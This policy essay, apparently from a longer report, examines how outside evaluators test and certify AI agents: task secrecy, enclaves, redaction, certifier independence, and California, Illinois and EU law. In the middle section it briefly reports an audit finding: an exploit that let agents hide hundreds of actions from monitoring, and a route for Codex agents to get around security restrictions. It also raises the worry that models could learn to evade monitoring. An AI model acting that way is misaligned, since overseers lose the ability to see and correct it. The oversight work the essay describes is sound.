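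The gap wouldn't prove that the developer broke its promise, because the developer may have honestly fixed the faults that the old tasks exposed. Either way, 70 percent is the better estimate of how the agent will do with customers. The held-back tasks have now passed through the developer's servers too, so the evaluator has to write new tasks before the next renewal.

An evaluator can also hide part of each task from the developer. If the evaluator runs the imitation websites on its own machines, the developer may see every page the agent opens, but not the pages the agent ignored or the scoring rules. A developer that wanted to train the agent for the test would have to guess what counted as a failure.

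Running the whole agent on neutral hardware would hide the tasks more completely, but it would put the model's weights in outside hands.

### Agreements, accounts and supervised rooms

The table compares six ways of protecting secrets. Most protect the developer, and only the enclave is designed to hide each side's property from the other.

| Protection | What it hides, and from whom | What it restricts | Use on large models |
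|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Confidential details, from the public and competitors | Publication more than testing | Common; METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under one |
| Limited account | Weights, and often the scaffold, from the evaluator | Tests of internals and of the company's own systems | Common |
| Supervised room with company laptops | Nothing from the evaluator, but it makes copying difficult | Use of the evaluator's own tools; private talks with staff | Used at OpenAI in July and August 2026 |
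| Staff restrictions | One company's secrets, from its competitors | Comparisons between companies; the supply of evaluators | Part of OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
| Secure enclave | The agent from the evaluator, and the tasks from the developer | Open-ended exploration; tests on live websites | No frontier agent is known to have gone through one |
| Cryptographic proof | Weights, from the evaluator and the public | Long runs, which would take too much computation | Only on models much smaller than the frontier |

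A non-disclosure agreement can give the developer a great deal of power over what testers publish, even if it barely restricts the testing. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard agreement in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and it reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

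The limited accounts that METR used for that evaluation had a different drawback. They gave METR the final model and the raw chain of thought, but not OpenAI's internal systems. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported misbehaviour by the model. If future models misbehaved less, however, METR would want to know whether they had improved or had learned to evade the company's monitoring. It considers this impossible to establish through the usual pre-release testing.

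METR and Redwood Research got further in their three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. In return, they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the repairs.

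Close supervision evidently didn't stop the researchers from finding serious faults, though a limited account would almost certainly not have been enough for this work. Secrecy had a larger effect on what the public learned than on the testing. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

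Reuters reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluators were discussing whether company employees should observe embedded teams as they worked. These observers may matter more when the evidence comes from conversations with employees, because an employee who knows about an embarrassing failure is probably less likely to mention it with a colleague in the room.

They were also discussing whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The rule would reduce the risk of leaks. But if it applied to whole organisations, it would also prevent exercises like METR's pilot with four developers, in which the same evaluators could compare several companies. If it applied only to individuals, it would still leave fewer specialists available, and they are already scarce. Some evaluators already have milder rules. Apollo Research shares sensitive information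 with as few of its people as is practical, and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

### Enclaves and cryptographic proofs

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) called on-site work "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". They therefore looked for ways to make remote evaluation more secure against theft and manipulation by combining technical protections with legal agreements. Evaluators have since worked on site at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but few specialists are available, so technical protections for remote evaluation are still worth considering.

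A private test can run in a secure enclave, the kind of protected hardware that attestation uses. The developer encrypts the agent, and the evaluator encrypts the tasks. Each side checks the hardware's signed description of the software inside before releasing its key. The enclave then decrypts the agent and the tasks, runs the test, and outputs only the results that both sides agreed in advance to release.

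The agreement about results is the hard part, because an evaluator of agents needs full logs, and logs can reveal secrets. Limiting their size can protect the weights. If the model takes up one terabyte and the evaluator receives 300 logs of 100 kilobytes each, the logs total 30 megabytes, or 0.003 percent of the model, which is too little to hold the weights. But the system prompt would easily fit in one log. If the developer also insists on removing the prompt, the evaluator can't check whether the agent disobeyed an instruction or never received it.

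Tlaie and Farrell also list differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that readers can't infer the details of individual records. It suits averages over many people but would be a poor choice for a claim that the travel agent never pays without approval, because even a little noise would hide the difference between no failures and two.

An enclave also cuts the agent off from live websites, since any outside service it contacted would receive part of the task. The evaluator would have to put its imitation hotels inside the enclave as well, and might have to find a fault without seeing the software that caused it.

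Cryptographic proofs can show which model gave an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. They wouldn't hide the test tasks from the developer, which has to process the tasks to produce the proof. At five minutes per proof, a hotel booking that required 100 model calls would need more than eight hours of proving. The proofs also wouldn't show that the hotel site was realistic or that the evaluator had chosen sensible tasks.

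A much less demanding use of cryptography would help buyers check the evaluator. Before testing, the evaluator could publish a hash of its tasks and scoring rules, which reveals nothing about them. After retiring the tasks, it could publish them and the rules in full, and anyone could confirm that they matched the hash. If it also published a result for every task, this would show that it hadn't secretly dropped one that the agent failed.

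### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators and made promises about publication. According to Reuters, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published.

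In private negotiations, however, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person. Reuters also saw a contract of a type already in use, which could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

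Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. This is a large exception because new evaluators have no record of standing up to the company, so theirs are the reports that readers have the most reason to want published without its approval.

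OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Its earlier arrangements were stricter. It required approval of METR's post in June, and the evaluators in the summer pilot couldn't disclose redactions independently, although they expected more openness in future.

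Companies can also influence a report without deleting anything. METR and Redwood told readers they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of their findings.

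A company's request for time to fix a fault before publication is easier to defend than a right to approve what is published. Publishing an unrepaired weakness in the travel agent's payment controls would mostly help thieves. A company could abuse the delay by never finishing the repair, so the agreement needs a deadline after which the evaluator may publish anyway. A certifier, unlike someone who only writes a report, can also withhold the certificate until it has tested the repair. Buyers then don't rely on a faulty agent, even though they don't yet know what is wrong with it.

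### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for working on site, talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results, as well as cool-off periods. The company offered the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, "based on what each evaluation needs". The table lists terms from the parties' announcements, as quoted by the newsletter thezvi, and the newsletter's own account of Transluce's limits.

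| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and earlier versions from training, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Earlier versions of the model, logs and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
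| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research disclosed the most about its terms of access. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, those rules limit the work to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information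 is unfavourable.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it looks bad. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

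The terms on conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

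Requiring attestation is legitimate because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, but it also gives OpenAI power over information that is hard to get any other way. Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the monitors failed for a week in October. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and the relevant records are outside the agreed scope, the public will learn only that the company declined to confirm something.

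Critics compared these terms with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff message each other about their work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the agreements as better than nothing, but pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

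Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was now quietly retreating from. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms partly support his claim. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

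OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, stressed that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The assessors can examine training data and unreleased models that earlier outside testers rarely saw, but they still have much less freedom than an ordinary employee, who doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had called for "employee-equivalent access". According to UA.News, Apollo regards the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

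### Two ways to redact the same finding

Suppose an evaluator discovers that the travel agent ignores its user's spending limit when its currency conversion tool, Quillrate, fails. The developer's contract with the supplier keeps the tool's name confidential. The table shows the evaluator's original text and two possible redactions. All the details are invented.

| Version | Published text |
|---|---|
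| Original | When Quillrate stops responding, the agent ignores the user's spending limit. It overspent in 14 of 40 runs with Quillrate switched off, and in none of 400 runs with it working. |
| Finding still usable | When [an outside currency converter] stops responding, the agent ignores the user's spending limit. It overspent in 14 of 40 runs with the converter switched off, and in none of 400 runs with it working. |
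| Finding lost | When [redacted] stops responding, the agent [redacted]. It did so in [redacted] runs. The evaluator has informed the developer. |

A usable version of the published report hides the supplier's name but keeps everything a buyer needs. With that information, a travel company could have the agent stop whenever a currency conversion fails, or set a limit on the payment card. It could also estimate how often the problem would affect its customers. If the converter fails in one booking out of 200, and the agent overspends in 35 percent of those cases, about 18 bookings in every 10,000 would exceed the spending limit. If certification allowed no more than 10 overspends per 10,000 bookings, the agent wouldn't qualify.

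With the last version, the buyer can't do any of this or even know that the problem concerned money. A subtler redaction could be just as misleading. If the developer removed the condition and reported only the total of 14 failures in 440 runs, readers would think that the agent overspent about 3 percent of the time in ordinary use, when overspending is actually much rarer but easy to trigger.

Even a description can reveal the name, for instance if only one company sells such a converter to travel firms. The evaluator could then write "an outside tool that handles prices", which is vaguer but still warns the buyer what to watch for. A fault that attackers could trigger is harder to handle. If a dishonest hotel could make the converter fail and then raise its price, publishing the condition before the repair would put travellers at risk, so the evaluator should wait until the repair or the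 agreed deadline.

The evaluator should write the replacement wording, because it knows which details its conclusion depends on. The developer may object that the wording still reveals a secret, but it should not write a vaguer version itself. If they can't agree, someone outside both organisations who is bound to confidentiality could read the original and decide.

### What a certificate must disclose

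A certificate can keep more secrets than a detailed report, because the buyer mainly needs to know whether the verdict is right. But the buyer can't repeat the test, so it needs enough information to judge how far to trust the evaluator. A certificate for the travel agent should state at least:

- the version tested, and the tools, permissions and settings it had;
- each requirement, the number of runs, and the number and kind of failures;
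- any condition under which the agent breaks a requirement, described well enough for a buyer to avoid it;
- which evidence the evaluator asked for and didn't get, and how this limits the verdict;
- whether the developer could see the test tasks, and what terms governed keeping them or training on them;
- whether the developer could approve, delay or redact the text, and whether it removed anything important to the conclusions;
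- which repairs the evaluator has tested, and which it knows about only from the developer.

None of this requires publishing the system prompt, the suppliers' names or the test tasks. A statement about redactions can be as short as the one sentence METR included in its report on the four-company pilot, which said that no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions except where noted. A developer loses little by allowing such a sentence, and buyers should ask why if a report doesn't have one.

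The evaluator also needs the right to refuse a certificate and to say that it refused. Otherwise a developer could use the evaluator's duty of confidentiality to hide a failed test from the next evaluator. The evaluator could disclose only the version and the requirement it failed, leaving out details that would help a competitor or an attacker. If a developer won't even tell buyers the condition under which its agent overspends, the evaluator should withhold the certificate, because buyers would reasonably take a certificate to mean that the spending limit works.

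## Who may certify, and what the law requires

An evaluator that withholds a certificate may lose the developer's business, so buyers need to know who the evaluator is and who pays it. Feng and colleagues name government institutes, non-profits and companies as possible certifiers. The table compares them.

| Candidate | Expertise | Legal power | Funding | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
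| Government institute, such as Britain's AISI or the American CAISI | Experience with unreleased models, especially on national security risks | A law could let it demand access; for now it mostly relies on agreements | Taxes | Ministers may want to protect a national industry |
| Non-profit, such as METR | Deep knowledge of frontier agents, but few staff | None beyond its contracts | Mainly donations, sometimes with free computing from developers | It needs developers to invite it back |
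| Company, such as a testing or accountancy firm | Established audit procedures; experience with agents varies | None, unless a law gives its audits legal effect | Fees, usually from the developer | A developer that fails may go elsewhere |

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it may lack the capacity to certify hundreds of commercial agents. Politics can also interrupt its work, as when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

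Companies could grow to meet the demand, so they are the most likely certifiers of an ordinary product such as an AI travel agent, but they also have the most direct financial reason to be lenient. Government institutes are better suited to testing for dangerous capabilities, where there are fewer models to test and some of the evidence is classified.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Suppose two firms offer to certify the travel agent for the same fee, but one fails a third of the agents it tests and the other fails almost none. A developer in a hurry will probably choose the lenient firm, and the strict firm will lose business until it relaxes its standards, even if nobody offers a bribe.

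Evaluators can face pressure from developers even when they charge no fees. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Free computing can create a similar dependence. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that METR spent OpenAI's free credits for the Hugging Face investigation on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer for money, access and tools, and fixing one kind of dependence may not fix the others.

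#### Accreditation and standards

Under accreditation, a public body decides who is competent to certify and can withdraw its approval. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must describe their qualifications and methods. The state must write procedures for suspending or removing auditors, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity.

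The law lets these organisations accept payment from the company they assess "at reasonable market rates", provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for certifying the travel agent, but the developer can still take its next product to another organisation.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A shared standard can't force a developer to allow an outside evaluation, but it helps evaluators refuse bad terms, because the developer will have trouble finding another respected evaluator who accepts them.

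#### Assignment and pooled fees

The most direct way to stop developers from choosing lenient certifiers is to have someone else choose. In November 2026, a group of experts advising California recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. For an AI agent that books travel, an official could pick a firm at random from a list of qualified firms with experience of payment systems. This would work less well for rare skills, because if only two firms qualified, the developer would have a good chance of guessing which one would be picked.

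The European Union's AI Act already uses a weaker method. The provider of a high-risk system that needs outside assessment can usually choose its notified body, the Act's term for an officially designated assessor. The provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about approvals they refuse. Under a similar rule, certifiers of agents would learn of each other's failed tests.

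Pooled fees are meant to keep payment from influencing the certifier's decision. Developers pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their sales, and the fund pays the certifier the same amount whether an agent passes or fails. Anthropic proposed pooled or government funding in a policy framework released in June 2026, along with a possible licensing system for evaluators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators, quotes the proposal at length.

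Pooling fees isn't enough if developers can still choose their certifiers, because a certifier will want to be chosen again. Assigning certifiers without pooling fees leaves a similar problem if a developer can delay payment or dispute the bill. The two measures work best together, although certifiers would still depend on the industry as a whole for their income.

#### Liability and cooling-off periods

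Liability makes a certifier pay for some of the harm when it passes a bad agent. Whether this changes its behaviour depends on how likely the careless pass is to be discovered. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certifier expects $250,000 in profit from keeping a developer as a customer, and that losing a lawsuit over a careless pass would cost it $2 million. If the chance of losing such a case is 2 percent, the expected cost is $40,000, so leniency is profitable. If incident reports and published test results raised the chance to 20 percent, the expected cost would be $400,000, and leniency would lose money.

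Heavy liability could also deter non-profits from certifying agents, since they may have few assets and be unable to buy enough insurance. A law could limit their liability to cases of negligence, such as claiming to have run tests they never ran.

Testers may also be tempted to favor a company they hope to work for, which cooling-off periods are meant to address. California's AB 1405, the companion law to SB 813, bars an auditor from assigning anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, according to the bill history published by CalMatters. The later text has no such ban, so a tester could pass the travel agent and apply for a job with its developer as soon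 as the audit ends.

AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. A firm that helped the developer design its payment controls couldn't audit them. The same rule would make sense for a firm that helped write the autonomy case.

### Does any law require a test of a working agent?

No measure in the table requires every developer to give an outside evaluator a working agent before release, though none prevents a developer from doing so.

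| Measure | Whom it covers | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | AI auditors | Optional |
| Illinois' SB 315, as the legislature passed it in 2026 | Developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Yearly compliance audits, with no separate duty to test an agent |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Companies that sign it and develop the most capable general-purpose models | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions |
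| EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies | Some high-risk systems, chiefly biometric ones | Required in some cases |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six technology companies | No legal duty |

#### California

SB 813 expressly avoids making an audit "a condition of developing, deploying, or operating an AI system or model". *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. But from January 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state.

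Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" where these are "necessary for compliance with state law". A behavioural test of an agent may not fit this definition.

Suppose California passed a law requiring AI agents to get confirmation before they pay. An evaluator who made 300 test bookings to see whether the travel agent's confirmation screen worked would be assessing a control needed to comply with that law, so the test would probably be part of a covered audit. Without such a law, the test would probably not be covered, so the evaluator could sell a behaviour certificate without registering, and AB 1405's independence rules wouldn't apply to that work.

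The case for including some tests of frontier models is stronger. California law already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework that an agent will stop when a monitor detects an attack, an auditor could reasonably want to run the unreleased agent to see whether it stops.

An audit of internal controls might miss bad advice if the controls work as the company intends. The Assembly committee's analysis describes how American Airlines shared its computer booking system with other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the system always put American's flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended this as the commercial purpose of the system. An evaluator testing an AI travel agent could find the same bias by comparing its recommendations with the available flights.

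Earlier versions of SB 813 came closer to certifying products. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill would originally have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications, and to decertify any that no longer met the requirements. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the other side proved otherwise. By July 2026 the bill had dropped this presumption, but it still envisaged standards for the "operational effectiveness" of AI systems and defined an audit to include assessments against them.

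The enacted law is narrower. It makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from AI. A law firm, in a guide on Mondaq, takes this as a sign that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. But the wording isn't limited to audits that help the developer, so a customer whose agent overspent could presumably use a critical audit against the developer.

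SB 813 also requires the state to consider whether an approved organisation can assess the risks of a system "in operation". A private test agent is operating in the ordinary sense, but the phrase could refer only to systems that customers already use. The state could resolve this by explicitly mentioning unreleased systems in the criteria it has yet to write.

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom brought their deadlines forward. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the criteria for approved organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. It also asks for advice on making large frontier developers "embed designated independent verification organizations onsite in their labs".

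The advice, published in November, goes much further than the September laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a proposal for compulsory independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The state would license the testers. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would have sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings. A law along these lines could easily require a private test copy, but the recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

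#### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois' SB 315 would require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the California committee's summary. The auditor would check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own safety framework, and would get all the materials reasonably necessary for the work. Those materials could include a working agent if the framework made a claim that only a test could check, but the audit need not take place before a particular product is released. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

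A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation's auditors would have access to unredacted materials, staff and records. Like the Illinois bill, the draft focuses on the company's compliance. A small firm selling a travel agent built on somebody else's model would probably fall outside both.

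In a June 2026 essay quoted by the committee, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a system closer to aircraft certification, with mandatory outside testing of models above a computing-power threshold and authority to block or reverse a release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They would provide little evidence about routine behavior, such as whether an agent asks before booking a hotel.

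The White House chose a voluntary approach. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes an agreement between President Trump and the heads of six technology companies. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Buyers and journalists can hold the companies to their public promise of outside auditing, but no court can enforce it.

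#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice comes nearer to requiring a private test before release. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model that may pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Tests should reproduce the scaffolding and tools that people are expected to use with the model, so an evaluator may well test a working agent. But the evaluator assesses whether the model poses a systemic risk and doesn't certify the finished product.

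The AI Act gives notified bodies stronger powers over high-risk systems. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's technical documents and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". It can also get access to the trained model, but only when it needs this to assess the system and has exhausted other reasonable means.

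This gives an outside body a legal basis to test a working system before sale and then issue a certificate. The certificate can expire, and the provider must seek approval for changes that could affect compliance. However, the procedure applies mainly to biometric systems. Providers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list, such as software for screening job applicants, assess their own systems. The list doesn't include ordinary AI travel agents.

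### Industry's objections

Trade associations opposed California's bills. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission proposed in an earlier version of SB 813 couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies, by contrast, bring together thousands of specialists. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, replied that a standing body could update its standards as the technology changed, whereas technical rules written into a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

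The legislature partly accepted the Chamber's point. Instead of a commission, the final law requires a state agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This adds expertise, but it also gives developers a role in shaping the criteria for their auditors.

TechNet, another trade association, warned that companies would face conflicting requirements because Ohio and Connecticut were also considering frameworks. SB 813 addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept similar audits where practicable. But California can't make other states accept its audits, so TechNet's concern would remain if each state wrote its own test for the same AI travel agent.

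Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues for outside auditors because the public can't expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In a joint letter about an earlier version of the bill, the Chamber, TechNet and two other trade associations didn't reject independent audits in principle, but asked for auditors with recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct. They called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

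The shortage of competent evaluators is a good reason to set up a register and standards before making certification compulsory. If California required a certificate for every agent next year, developers would either wait months for a competent evaluator or buy quick approval from a weak one, much as websites bought privacy seals from TRUSTe. Starting with the largest developers, as Illinois' bill does, would reduce the demand for evaluators. Certification of smaller developers' products would then depend on pressure from buyers and from businesses such as banks and card companies, which could refuse to let an uncertified AI travel agent make payments.
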